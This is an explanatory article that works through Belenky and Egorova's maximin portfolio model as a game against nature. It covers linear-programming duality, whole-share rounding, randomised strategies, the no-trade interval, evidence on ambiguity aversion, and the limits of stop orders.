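The minus signs are there because Belenky and Egorova write the budget as −100*x*₁ − 50*x*₂ ≥ −15,000.

The trader's programme and nature's programme are a dual pair, so their optimal values are equal. Let *V* be this common value, *x*\* the trader's best portfolio and *w*\* nature's best plan. The portfolio *x*\* pays at least *V* whatever prices nature sets, and no portfolio the trader can afford pays more than *V* against *w*\*. So *x*\* pays exactly *V* against *w*\*, and the two choices form a saddle point, where neither player can gain by deviating alone. The order of play does not matter either, because the trader would get no more than *V* even if nature had to announce *w*\* before she bought anything.

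Belenky and Egorova's theorem covers any trader whose constraints and price sets are linear. Their proof takes the duality step from Belen'kii's 1981 paper on planning. The trader must have at least one allowed portfolio, and she always does because she can buy nothing. Her budget keeps the set of allowed portfolios bounded.

Nature's set must also contain at least one list of prices. A trader might accidentally break this condition by, for instance, capping each airline's price at 100 while requiring a total of at least 210. With no prices for nature to choose from, the trader could raise her weights without limit. The software would then report that the programme has no maximum, which is a sign that her beliefs contradict each other.

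Belenky and Egorova also assume that prices have an upper bound, which bounds nature's set. A trader who only buys does not need this assumption, because neither her shares nor the prices can be negative, so the payoff cannot fall below zero. She would need it if the payoff included borrowed shares, since the cost of buying them back could rise without limit.

The saddle point is for the game in which the trader can buy fractions of a share. If she must buy whole shares, the duality step still works, but her programme becomes mixed-integer, and *V* is only an upper bound on her guaranteed result.

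### The example worked through

In Belenky and Egorova's example, the trader has 15,000 dollars to spend, 5,000 of it from the short sale. Four prices with two limits each give eight weights, *h*₁ to *h*₈. The odd-numbered weights go with lower limits and the even-numbered ones with upper limits. Her programme is to maximise

100*h*₁ − 115*h*₂ + 75*h*₃ − 100*h*₄ + 35*h*₅ − 50*h*₆ + 50*h*₇ − 65*h*₈

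subject to

- *h*₁ − *h*₂ ≤ 0.6*x*₁
- *h*₃ − *h*₄ ≤ 0.4*x*₁
- *h*₅ − *h*₆ ≤ 0.7*x*₂
- *h*₇ − *h*₈ ≤ 0.3*x*₂
- 100*x*₁ + 50*x*₂ ≤ 15,000

with no variable below zero.

Belenky and Egorova solved the linear program with the mathematical software Maple 7, but it is easy enough to solve by hand. Raising *h*₂ by 1 allows *h*₁ to rise by 1, which changes the total by 100 − 115 = −15. The best value of *h*₂ is therefore zero, and by the same reasoning so are those of *h*₄, *h*₆ and *h*₈. The odd-numbered weights should then be as large as the constraints allow, so *h*₁ = 0.6*x*₁, *h*₃ = 0.4*x*₁, *h*₅ = 0.7*x*₂ and *h*₇ = 0.3*x*₂. The total becomes 90*x*₁ + 39.5*x*₂.

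| Security | Cost | Worst price if right | Worst price if wrong | Weighted worst value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 50 = 39.5 | 0.79 |

Security 1 gives more per dollar, so she spends all 15,000 dollars on it and buys 150 shares. The weights are *h*₁ = 90 and *h*₃ = 60, and the guaranteed result is 100 × 90 + 75 × 60 = 13,500 dollars.

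Nature's programme provides a check. Two of its weights go with the conditions that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are not negative, and they can be set to zero. Writing *u* for the remaining weight, the one on the budget, nature minimises 15,000*u* subject to

100*u* ≥ 0.6*y*₁ + 0.4*z*₁ and 50*u* ≥ 0.7*y*₂ + 0.3*z*₂.

At the lowest prices, the first condition requires *u* to be at least 0.9 and the second at least 0.79. The smallest *u* that meets both is 0.9, and 15,000 × 0.9 is again 13,500.

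This 0.9 is the dual price of capital, the guaranteed value that one more dollar would add. Security 2 costs 50 dollars, so it would have to add 45 to the payoff to be worth buying, but it adds only 39.5. The trader buys only securities whose worst weighted value matches the dual price of the money they cost. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) derives this rule, called complementary slackness, from the equality of the primal and dual optimal values. At a dual price of 0.9, each dollar she spends loses ten cents of guaranteed value, but she spends it anyway because the payoff excludes unspent cash.

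The dual price of capital changes when she adds constraints. Suppose she limits herself to 100 shares of security 1. She buys 100 of them for 10,000 dollars and spends the other 5,000 on 100 shares of security 2, which guarantees 9,000 + 3,950 = 12,950. An extra dollar would now go into security 2, so the dual price of capital is only 0.79. The limit has a dual price of 11, because raising it by one share would add 90 dollars from security 1 but move 100 dollars out of security 2, which loses 79.

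### Why nature always makes the same move

In this example, the lowest prices are nature's best reply to every portfolio, so the trader could have found the answer by dividing each security's worst weighted value by its cost and buying the one with the highest ratio. Because the budget is her only constraint, she puts all her money into one security unless two tie for the highest ratio.

The upper limits do not affect the solution. If the trader thought that security 1 could reach 1,000 instead of 115, she would buy the same 150 shares with the same guarantee. The upper limit of 65 on security 2 would matter for the 100 shares that she has borrowed and must buy back, but the payoff omits that debt.

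She would buy 150 shares of security 1 for any direction probabilities that the model allows. The model requires both to be above 0.5, so security 1 guarantees at least 0.875 per dollar, and a higher *p*⁺ raises that figure. Security 2 guarantees at most 0.85, and a higher *p*⁻ lowers it. The forecasting test that she takes beforehand would affect only the size of the guarantee.

Belenky and Egorova suggest that the solution also shows the trader which prices to expect, and that she could use them when deciding what to borrow. Their software returned 35 and 50 for security 2. But she holds none of it, so its price does not affect her payoff, and nature could choose any *y*₂ and *z*₂ whose weighted value is no more than 45. For example, prices of 40 and 55 have a weighted value of 44.5 and also belong to a saddle point. The prices are a worst case for the portfolio she holds, and give little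 information about securities outside it.

The players respond to each other only when a constraint links prices. Suppose security 2 is replaced by a second airline with the same cost of 100 and the same ranges as security 1. As before, the two prices total at least 160 if she is wrong. Putting all 15,000 dollars into one airline still guarantees 13,500. Buying 75 shares of each guarantees 15,000 if she is right and 75 × 160 = 12,000 if she is wrong. The overall guarantee is then 0.6 × 15,000 + 0.4 × 12,000 = 13,800.

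Against this even split, nature does equally well with prices of 75 and 85, 85 and 75, or 80 and 80, but only 80 and 80 belongs to the saddle point. If nature committed to 75 and 85, the trader would move all her money into the second airline and get 150 × (60 + 34) = 14,100. At 80 and 80 she gains nothing by changing the split, and the dual price of capital is 0.92.

### Games and linear programmes

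The airline case is a small example of the games for which John von Neumann proved his minimax theorem in 1928. In these games each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. The payoffs form a table, and the maximising player picks the row while the minimising player picks the column. For each 100 dollars that the trader invests, the airline game is:

| | Nature sets 75 and 85 | Nature sets 85 and 75 |
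|---|---|---|
| First airline | 90 | 94 |
| Second airline | 94 | 90 |

Von Neumann proved that the highest average payoff the row player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff to which the column player can limit her. Here that value is 92, and each player mixes two strategies equally. The trader divides her money equally, which has the same effect as tossing a coin, and nature's equal mixture corresponds to a price of 80 for both airlines.

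According to von Stengel, George Dantzig explained his early ideas about linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem. Converting a game into a linear programme is easier than the reverse. The row player maximises *v*, subject to her mixed strategy having an expected payoff of at least *v* against every column, and the column player solves the dual.

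In 1951 Dantzig did the reverse, building a symmetric game from the coefficients of any linear programme and its dual. Each player has one option for every variable in the two programmes, plus an extra option that an optimal strategy plays with probability *t*. If *t* is positive, dividing the other probabilities by *t* gives the solutions to both programmes. If *t* is zero and the extra option would lose against the optimal strategy, at least one of the programmes has no feasible solution. If *t* is zero and the extra option would break even, the strategy does not show whether the programmes have solutions.

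Even a simple linear programme can give Dantzig's game an optimal strategy with *t* = 0. One example is maximising *x*₁ − *x*₂ subject to *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 1, with neither variable negative. The maximum is 1, reached for instance at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Raising both variables by the same amount leaves *x*₁ − *x*₂ unchanged, so playing the options for *x*₁ and *x*₂ with probability one half each is an optimal strategy in the game, with *t* = 0.

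Dantzig pointed out this gap himself. The usual fix relied on Farkas' lemma, a result about when linear inequalities have a solution. Adler (2013), in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, objected that this is circular, since the lemma is enough to prove strong duality without any game. He offered two repairs. The first limits the sum of the variables to a bound high enough that it cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. This rules out *t* = 0, but Adler can calculate such a bound only for fractions and other algebraic numbers, not for all real numbers. The second works for any real numbers and solves a series of games, at most one for each variable. Each uninformative answer identifies variables that can be eliminated, leaving a smaller problem. Von Stengel later added a single row to Dantzig's game, so that every maximin strategy either solves both programmes or proves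 that at least one has no feasible solution.

None of this casts doubt on the trader's result, because she converts a game into a linear programme, and that direction never had a gap. Her game is more general than von Neumann's in another way, since she chooses from a polyhedron of affordable portfolios instead of a finite list of options. Lahiri (2025), in *Additively-Separable Sum Linear Programming Games*, studies a game in which one player chooses from a bounded polyhedron and the other picks at random from a finite list, and shows that its equilibria correspond to the solutions of dual pairs of linear programmes. The value of his game comes from a bilinear payoff plus a linear term for each player, the form Belen'kii treated in 1980.

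Games with infinitely many strategies are generally harder to solve. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker called for a general method of computing their solutions, and *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) describes the problems they raised as only partially resolved. A trader who can buy fractions of a share has infinitely many portfolios, but linear programming can still solve her game because the strategy sets are polyhedral and the payoff is bilinear.

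### How large a programme computers can solve

Mathematicians had long wanted a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have. Whether one exists was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list, and Natura, in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026), still treated the question as open. OpenAI settled it that November, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, adds that a computer has checked the proofs. Since games convert easily into linear programmes, the algorithm also covers the trader's game with fractional shares.

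In practice, people have solved very large programmes without it. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved an artificial network-flow problem with 13.6 billion variables in 1,905 seconds, using 76 graphics processors. They also solved a benchmark with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight graphics processors, compared with 21 hours on conventional processors in an earlier study. Their method alternates between small steps in a programme's variables and small steps in those of its dual. Applied to the trader's programme, it would adjust her shares and weights and nature's prices in turn until neither side had much left to gain.

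The same solver took eight hours on one benchmark with 32 million variables and failed on another of that size, so difficulty does not depend on size alone. Its solutions are also approximate, with a tolerance of about one in a million, or roughly a cent on a guarantee of 13,500 dollars.

Belenky and Egorova presented the ability to handle millions of variables as an advantage of their approach, but a trader is unlikely to need that many. If she considered 10,000 securities and gave every price its own range, her programme would have 50,000 variables (10,000 share quantities and 40,000 weights) and 20,001 constraints. The largest programme that Deza and colleagues solved has about 270,000 times as many variables.

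## Whole shares and mixed-integer programming

Belenky and Egorova's trader buys whole shares, so her exact guaranteed result comes from the same programme with one more condition:

maximise ⟨*b*, *h*⟩ over *x* and *h*, subject to *hA* ≤ *xD*, *Bx* ≥ *d*, *h* ≥ 0, and every entry of *x* a whole number, 0 or more.

This is a mixed-integer programme because the share numbers *x* must be whole, while the weights *h* on nature's constraints can be any non-negative number.

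The duality step still works with whole shares because Belenky and Egorova apply it to one portfolio at a time. Nature's prices still vary continuously, so for each whole-number portfolio the minimum payoff equals the highest floor, as before. The trader can afford only finitely many such portfolios, so one of them has the highest minimum payoff, and that portfolio also has the highest floor.

The argument from nature's side fails when the trader can hold only whole shares. It requires an upper bound on what the trader can earn at known prices, and the best bound from linear programming may be higher than any whole-number portfolio can earn. The game may then have no saddle point.

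Dropping the whole-number condition keeps every portfolio the trader could already choose and adds new ones, so the value of the linear programme is an upper bound on her guaranteed result with whole shares. In Belenky and Egorova's example the two are equal, because 15,000 dollars buys exactly 150 shares at 100 dollars. With 15,050 dollars, the linear programme's optimum is 150.5 shares of security 1, which would guarantee 13,545 dollars. The best whole-share portfolio is 150 shares of security 1 and one of security 2, which guarantees 13,539.50 dollars.

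### When rounding fails

The gap is wider when a share costs a large part of the budget. Suppose the trader has 100 dollars. Share A costs 60 and has a guaranteed value of 66, and share B costs 45 and has a guaranteed value of 49. Unspent cash counts at face value in this example, unlike in Belenky and Egorova's payoff.

| Portfolio | Cash left | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 1⅔ A (linear programme) | 0 | 110 |
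| 1 A (rounded down) | 40 | 106 |
| 1 B | 55 | 104 |
| 2 B | 10 | 108 |

Share A gives more per dollar, so the linear programme puts everything into A. Rounding down leaves the trader with one A and 40 dollars, which is not enough for a B. She does better by buying two Bs. If the payoff left out cash, rounding would cost her far more, since one A is worth 66 and two Bs are worth 98.

Solvers usually find the true optimum by branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and uses linear programmes to rule some of them out. Here the linear programme's solution is 1⅔ A, so the solver considers two cases, at most one A and at least two. Two As cost 120, which rules out the second case. In the first, the linear programme's solution is one A and 0.89 of a B, worth 109.56, so the solver splits again into no B and at least one B. With no B, the best portfolio is one A, worth 106, which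 becomes the best whole-number result so far. With at least one B, the linear programme's solution is one B and 0.92 of an A, worth 109.50. After one more split on A and one on B, the solver ends at two Bs, worth 108. The solver can drop any case whose linear programme has an optimum no higher than the best whole-number result so far, which often lets it skip nearly all the portfolios.

The gap becomes negligible when the budget is large compared with share prices. With 10,000 dollars instead of 100, the linear programme's guaranteed value is 11,000. Rounding down gives 166 As and 40 dollars, worth 10,996, while the best portfolio is 165 As, two Bs and 10 dollars, worth 10,998. Rounding still costs 2 dollars, now only about 0.02% of the total. When the linear programme puts everything into one security, rounding down leaves less than the price of one share unspent. Other constraints can make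 rounding harder. For example, rounding down may break a rule that the trader must hold at least 2.5% of her money in some share.

Belenky and Egorova recommend using the upper bound in practice. They expect the mixed-integer programme to take too long at realistic sizes and point out that traders usually buy far more than one share of each security. Theoretical work since Markowitz has also treated share numbers as continuous. Their best argument is that the trader knows her price ranges only approximately. If she lowers the worst price of security 1 from 75 to 74, the guarantee on 150 shares falls by 60 dollars, more than ten times the 5.50-dollar gap in the example with 15,050 dollars.

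However, the upper bound of 110 in the example is not a guarantee, because no portfolio secures it. After rounding, the trader should therefore find nature's minimum for the rounded portfolio by solving one more small linear programme. This gives her a result she can secure, here 106, so the true optimum lies between 106 and 110. If the difference matters to her, she can run the mixed-integer programme.

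### Drawing lots

Whole shares also prevent a trader from hedging, but tossing a coin can sometimes recover part of what she loses. Suppose she can afford only one share and has two to choose from, one of which nature will make worth 1.2 and the other 0.8. Either choice guarantees only 0.8, because nature can make the share she picks the bad one. If she lets a fair coin decide and nature has to set the prices before the toss, she gets ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1.0 on average, whichever share is worth more.

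The coin would not help against an opponent who saw it land before setting prices. A price-taking trader need not worry about that, but the 1.0 is only an average, and she still ends with 0.8 half the time. If she could buy half of each share, she would have 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for certain, without the coin.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, show that this kind of randomising cannot reduce risk if the measure of risk is convex, so that it never penalises diversification, and the set of options is also convex, so that the trader can choose any blend of two options. Divisible shares satisfy the second condition, but whole shares do not. Without that condition, for any ambiguity-averse measure of risk that meets a mild continuity condition, they construct a problem in which drawing lots beats every fixed choice. In one example, a player names one of *K*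 colours and draws a ball from an urn whose mixture she does not know. She loses a dollar if the ball has her colour and wins a dollar otherwise. If she settles on one colour, the urn might contain only that colour, and she would be certain to lose. If she picks each colour with equal probability, she loses with probability 1/*K* whatever the urn contains, so with ten colours she wins 80 cents on average.

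They also describe a manager who must choose one of five projects while nature shifts the odds against them, within a limit on the total shift. The best single project guarantees an average of 0.2168 million dollars. They report 0.5547 million for a lottery over the other four, but this must be a mistake, because the lottery they print averages only about 0.54 million even before nature shifts any odds. Their conclusion that a lottery can guarantee more than any single project still holds. A coin toss between the two projects with the highest averages guarantees about 0.68 million, because the limit prevents nature from shifting the odds as far against both projects as it could against one.

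A trader who draws lots may not want to obey the result. Suppose she could also buy a bond that will be worth 0.9 for certain. Before the toss, she prefers the coin's 1.0 to the bond. After it, she is about to buy a share that guarantees only 0.8, so she would rather have the bond. Delage and colleagues suggest that she commit in advance, for instance by having someone else carry out the result or by agreeing to pay a penalty if she ignores it. They accept that some people will see the problem as a reason to reject any criterion that rewards randomising.

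In *The value of randomized solutions in mixed-integer distributionally robust optimization problems*, Delage and Saif (2018) prove that when nature chooses a probability distribution, a decision-maker's gain from randomizing is at most the gap between the optimal values of the whole-number problem and its continuous version. The gain equals this gap if she maximizes her worst-case expected payoff, the payoff is linear in her choice, and every option in the continuous version is a weighted average of whole-number options. In that case, she needs to randomize over at most *n* + 1 options, where *n* is the number of variables.

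The condition matters for shares A and B. The portfolio of 1⅔ A is not a blend of whole-number portfolios that the trader can afford, and every blend of affordable ones is worth at most 108, so drawing lots cannot recover the last 2 dollars. Drawing lots helps only when nature's worst prices depend on which portfolio she holds, as with the two shares worth 1.2 and 0.8.

The experiments by Delage and Saif show the same pattern. In ten artificial problems, each matching 100 tasks to 100 suppliers at uncertain costs, drawing lots cut the worst average cost by up to 47.14%. The gain was zero when nature had no freedom. It was also zero when nature could push every cost to the top of its range, because nature's best move was then the same against every plan. In problems about where to build facilities, drawing lots cut the worst average cost by at most 1.87% when the facilities had unlimited capacity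 and 3.77% when capacity was limited. Delage and Saif suggest that drawing lots helps most when each plan uses only a few of the many uncertain quantities. A plan in the matching problem uses 100 of the 10,000 costs. A trader who may hold only five of 500 shares is in a similar position, though Delage and Saif did not test portfolios.

### A mixed strategy as a portfolio

A trader who buys repeatedly can build a portfolio by choosing each purchase at random. Gorelik and Zolotova (2023), in *Methods for Determining Optimal Mixed Strategies in Matrix Games with Correlated Random Payoffs*, consider an investor who makes a long series of purchases. She draws each one using the probabilities of her optimal mixed strategy, and her holdings end up close to those proportions. In their model she knows the probabilities of nature's states, so she faces risk rather than ambiguity, but the idea also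 applies to the coin.

A trader who makes 100 purchases can alternate between the two shares and be sure of 1.0 per share. If she instead tosses a coin for each purchase, the chance that she ends with between 40 and 60 of the first share is about 96%. Even a 60–40 split is worth at least 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.96 per share, compared with a worst case of 0.8 for a single purchase. Randomising is useful only when she cannot divide her money between the shares.

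A single draw and a portfolio also differ in risk, although their averages are the same. Gorelik and Zolotova calculate the variance from the covariances between the shares, as for a portfolio. For equal parts of the two opposite shares, this variance is zero, whereas a single coin toss can leave the trader with 0.8 or 1.2.

### How large a whole-number problem computers can solve

Whether computing time is a problem, as Belenky and Egorova worry, depends on the trader's constraints. If each security has its own price range and a budget is her only constraint, she faces a knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with the most valuable items. A computer can solve it by finding the best portfolio for a budget of $1, then $2, and so on up to the full amount. With 10,000 securities priced in whole dollars and a budget of $15,000, this takes about 150 million simple steps, or a few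 seconds at most.

Linked prices and limits on the number of holdings make the problem harder. Each extra holding adds trading and monitoring costs, so researchers have studied such limits, mostly in portfolios chosen for low variance. According to *Safe screening rules for portfolio optimization with linear and cardinality constraints* (2026), choosing a low-variance portfolio under such a limit is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every large case. Better solvers have made it easier to find portfolios and prove them optimal, but large cases remain slow to solve.

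The size of the problems solved varies widely. *Markowitz-based cardinality constrained portfolio selection using Asexual Reproduction Optimization (ARO)* (2021) lists an exact solution with 3,897 assets from 1996, but several later studies stopped at 200 or 500. A 2010 study that required round lots (purchases in fixed multiples of shares) covered 98. The number of holdings also matters. According to *A Scalable Algorithm For Sparse Portfolio Selection* (2018), no earlier method had been shown to handle between 500 and 3,200 securities with 20 to 50 holdings.

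Fewer researchers have combined such limits with a worst case. *Cardinality-constrained Distributionally Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Kobayashi, Takano and Nakata, 2021) presents an exact algorithm for a limited number of holdings when an adversary chooses the distribution of returns. The algorithm was significantly faster than a leading general solver for problems of that type. Delage and Saif's matching problems, each with 10,000 yes-or-no variables, took a commercial solver more than nine hours on average on a personal computer, and some took more than two days. Allowing decisions to be drawn by lot reduced the average to just over six hours.

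When exact methods are too slow, researchers use approximate searches. In *Large-Scale Portfolio Optimization Problem Under Cardinality Constraint With Enhanced Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ramezani and Abouei Ardakan (2026) improve a search that repeatedly alters and recombines good portfolios. Such a search cannot prove that its answer is the best. A trader in Belenky and Egorova's game could still use one safely, because a single linear programme gives the guaranteed result of the portfolio it finds, and the upper bound limits how much better any other portfolio could be.

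## What the guaranteed result does and does not guarantee

Belenky and Egorova's trader starts with 10,000 dollars and buys 150 shares of security 1, which have a guaranteed result of 13,500 dollars. She could lose more than half her money even if both prices stay within the ranges she gave, so the guaranteed result does not mean a certain profit of 3,500 dollars.

### An average of two worst cases

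The 150 shares are worth at least 15,000 dollars if her forecast for security 1 is right and at least 150 × 75 = 11,250 if it is wrong. The 13,500 is the average of these two minimums, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The shares can end up worth less than 13,500, because her forecast has a 40% chance of being wrong, and they may then be worth only 11,250.

The 13,500 is the lowest expected value of the portfolio consistent with the trader's beliefs, although Belenky and Egorova call it simply the expected value. Prices may turn out better than the worst case. For example, if security 1 ended at 105 whenever she was right and at 85 whenever she was wrong, the shares would be worth 14,550 on average.

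Even as a limit on an average, 13,500 holds only if her success rate is 60%. If she is right only half the time, the limit falls to 13,125. The 11,250 depends only on the price staying at 75 or above, not on her skill, so it is the figure that matters to someone who makes the trade once.

### The debt she still owes

Both figures leave out the 100 borrowed shares of security 2. Belenky and Egorova warn that the guaranteed result determines only the trader's strategy, not the financial result of using it. They explain that the payoff leaves out some of her wealth, including the cash remaining after her purchases. They add that borrowed shares due back at *t* + 1 would require a different payoff, but hers are due later.

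Even with a later due date, however, she still owes 100 shares at *t* + 1, and they have a market price, just like the shares she still holds. The worst price for shares she owes is the highest one, which is 50 if she is right about security 2 and 65 if she is wrong. The weighted worst price is therefore 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 65 = 54.50. The debt comes to 5,450 dollars, which leaves her with 13,500 − 5,450 = 8,050 dollars. If both forecasts fail and both prices reach their limits, she has 11,250 − 6,500 = 4,750 dollars.

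| Plan | Average of worst cases | Outright worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 150 shares, debt left out | 13,500 | 11,250 |
| 150 shares, debt included | 8,050 | 4,750 |
| 100 shares bought with her own cash | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| No trade | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Leaving out the debt also makes borrowing look better than it is. If the broker lent her 200 shares of security 2 instead of 100, she could buy 200 shares of security 1, and her guaranteed result would rise to 18,000. But with the debt included, the average of the worst cases would fall to 7,100 and the single worst case to 2,000.

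### When she may keep her cash

Belenky and Egorova write that the financial result is easy to calculate once the trader has her strategy. The table supports this, but it also shows that she would choose a different strategy if the payoff counted her cash.

To include it, one can start from the trader's 10,000 dollars and add the gain or loss on each trade, as Belenky and Egorova do for futures contracts. The problem is still a linear programme, with four possible trades.

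| Trade | Price today | Worst weighted price | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy security 1 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Buy security 2 | 50 | 39.50 | −10.50 |
| Sell security 1 short | 100 | 109 | −9 |
| Sell security 2 short | 50 | 54.50 | −4.50 |

All four lose money. She also cannot offset one with another, because nature sets the two prices separately. The maximin strategy is therefore not to trade, and the guaranteed result is 10,000.

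The forecast probabilities don't affect the guaranteed result. Nature can leave both prices unchanged whether the trader's forecasts are right or wrong, so no portfolio can guarantee more than holding cash does, even if the forecasts are right 99% of the time.

To do better than cash, she has to commit herself to a minimum rise. Suppose that the price rises by at least *u* with probability *p*, and otherwise may fall by as much as *d*. In the worst case she gains *u* with probability *p* and loses *d* with probability 1 − *p*, so buying beats cash only if

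*p* × *u* > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

For security 1, *p* is 0.6 and *d* is 25, so 0.6*u* must exceed 10 and *u* must exceed 16.67. But the trader thinks the price can rise by 15 at most. Even if it rose by the full 15 every time she was right, her expected result in the worst case would be 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 25 = −1 per share.

The same condition gives the success rate she needs for a given minimum rise, *d*/(*u* + *d*). With a possible fall of 25, she must be right more than 62.5% of the time if the minimum rise is 15, and more than 71.4% of the time if it is 10. The best Russian analyst in the HSE study was right 56% of the time. At that rate, the minimum rise would have to be almost 20. Narrower price ranges would make the condition easier to meet, but she would need some evidence for them.

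Security 2 is more promising. For a short sale, *u* is the minimum fall if she is right and *d* the largest rise if she is wrong. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 15, the minimum fall only has to exceed 6.43, and she thinks the price could fall by as much as 15. Suppose she thinks it will drop to 40 or lower if she is right. Buying back a share then costs at most 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 65 = 47.50 on average, so she gains at least 2.50 a share on average. She should then borrow the 100 shares, sell them and keep the money. In Belenky and Egorova's example, the short sale only pays for security 1, but it comes much closer to being worthwhile than the purchase does.

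The original trade may still be a reasonable gamble. Belenky and Egorova's other model treats all the prices within a range as equally likely, and divides the chance of a wrong forecast evenly between a move in the opposite direction and no move. On those assumptions, a share of security 1 will be worth 102 dollars on average and a share of security 2 about 45.88. The trader will then have 150 × 102 − 100 × 45.875 = 10,712.50 dollars on average, or 7% more than she started with. But this calculation needs a probability distribution, which she said she did not have.

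### The no-trade interval

Suppose today's price of security 1 changes while the trader's beliefs about tomorrow's prices stay the same. She buys if the price is below 90, the lowest average price her beliefs allow, and sells short if it is above 109, the highest. Between 90 and 109 she does nothing. The actual price of 100 is inside this interval, and security 2's price of 50 is inside its own interval, from 39.50 to 54.50.

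The economists James Dow and Sergio Werlang found such an interval in a more general theory. They set it out in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988) and published it in *Econometrica* as *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (1992). Their investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. Her probabilities are "non-additive", meaning that they need not add up to one, and the missing part represents her doubt.

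A share will be worth either 130 or 90, and an investor gives a rise a weight of 0.3 and a fall a weight of 0.5. She assigns the remaining 0.2 to whichever outcome would hurt her. If she buys, she adds it to the fall, so the share is worth 0.3 × 130 + 0.7 × 90 = 102 to her. If she sells short, she adds it to the rise and expects to pay 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 90 = 110 to buy the share back. She therefore stays out at any price from 102 to 110. If she has more doubt and lowers the two weights to 0.2 and 0.4, the interval widens to between 98 and 114. Dow and Werlang proved that, in general, greater aversion to uncertainty widens this interval.

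With ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, both calculations give 106, and the interval shrinks to a single price. Dow and Werlang point out that standard expected utility theory always predicts exactly one price at which the investor neither buys nor sells short, even if she strongly dislikes risk. Halving her investment halves her average gain but cuts its variance to a quarter, so a small enough purchase is worthwhile whenever the average gain is positive. Dislike of risk therefore explains small holdings more easily than it explains owning no shares.

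The trader's own interval works in the same way. Its width for security 1 is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19, the weighted average of the widths of her two price ranges. If she could name one exact price for each direction, the width would be zero.

With several securities, the interval becomes the set of all lists of average prices that nature could bring about. If today's prices are in that set, the trader does not trade. If they are not, some combination of purchases and short sales beats cash. Such a combination may exist even when each security's price is inside its own interval. Suppose shares in two airlines both cost 100 dollars, and she does not know whether either price will rise or fall but is sure that the first will end at least 5 dollars above the second. By buying a share of the first and selling a share of the second short, she guarantees herself at least 5 dollars.

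### Do people stay out of shares for this reason?

If ambiguity keeps people out of the market, those who dislike it should be less likely to own shares. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in US households in *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior*. They asked more than three thousand members of a representative internet panel questions modelled on Ellsberg's urns, with real rewards at stake. Half of the respondents were averse to ambiguity, 12% were neutral and 37% preferred it.

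*Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice* (2013), a revised version of the same study, reports that the share of people who own stocks was 3.9 percentage points lower among the ambiguity averse. Those people also held a smaller fraction of their wealth in shares, and were less likely to own foreign shares and more likely to own shares in the company they worked for. This fits the theory if people feel that they know their employer better than a foreign firm.

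Dimmock and colleagues describe the effect on share ownership as large, but it is a correlation, and people who dislike ambiguity may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. The gap of 3.9 points is also small enough that other reasons, such as having little money to invest, could explain much of why people own no shares.

The theory also makes the sharper prediction that the no-trade interval should be wide only for someone who both dislikes ambiguity and sees a lot of it in share prices. *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) tests this by looking at both people's attitudes to ambiguity and how ambiguous they think stock returns are. It uses matching probabilities to measure attitudes. A person's matching probability for an ambiguous bet is the known chance of winning that she finds equally attractive. If an urn holds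 two colours in unknown proportions and her matching probability is only 40% for either colour, she is ambiguity averse. Aversion went with lower share ownership only among people who saw stock returns as highly ambiguous, as the theory predicts.

They also found a rival explanation. Many people treat all uncertain events as closer to 50–50 than they are, and those who did so more strongly were less likely to own shares. Such a person might stay out of the market because she doubts that a 60% forecast is much better than a coin toss, not because she fears the worst.

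Outside finance, the literature review *Ambiguity aversion* cites a study in Laos, where ambiguity-averse farmers were less likely to use new varieties of rice. This is decent evidence that ambiguity makes some people avoid unfamiliar choices, but there is much less support for maximin as a description of how people generally choose. The 37% who preferred ambiguity do the opposite of what a maximin investor would do. Dimmock and colleagues also found that people tend to give unlikely ambiguous events too much weight, which could attract them to long shots that a maximin investor would reject.

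### The edge of the price range

Every figure so far depends on prices staying within the trader's ranges. Belenky and Egorova try to make sure of this with stop orders, which instruct a broker to trade as soon as a price reaches a set level. Their trader places one to sell security 1 at 75 and another to buy back security 2 at 65, to avoid unexpected losses beyond those prices.

A stop order does not fix the price of the trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders* explains that once the market reaches the stop price, the broker trades at whatever price is available, which can be far from the stop price when the market is moving fast. *Regulatory Notice 16-19* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, asks firms to tell their customers the same thing.

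Suppose security 1 closes at 90 one evening and opens at 60 the next morning after bad news. The stop order sells the 150 shares at about 60, for about 9,000 dollars instead of 11,250. If security 2 jumps to 80 the same morning, buying back 100 shares costs 8,000 dollars, and the trader has about 1,000 left. The outright worst case of 4,750 dollars is therefore not a floor either.

She could use a stop-limit order, which also sets the lowest price she will accept. If she sets that price at 75, her broker will not sell at 60. However, as the SEC notes, the order may not go through, and she will still own the shares if they drop to 40.

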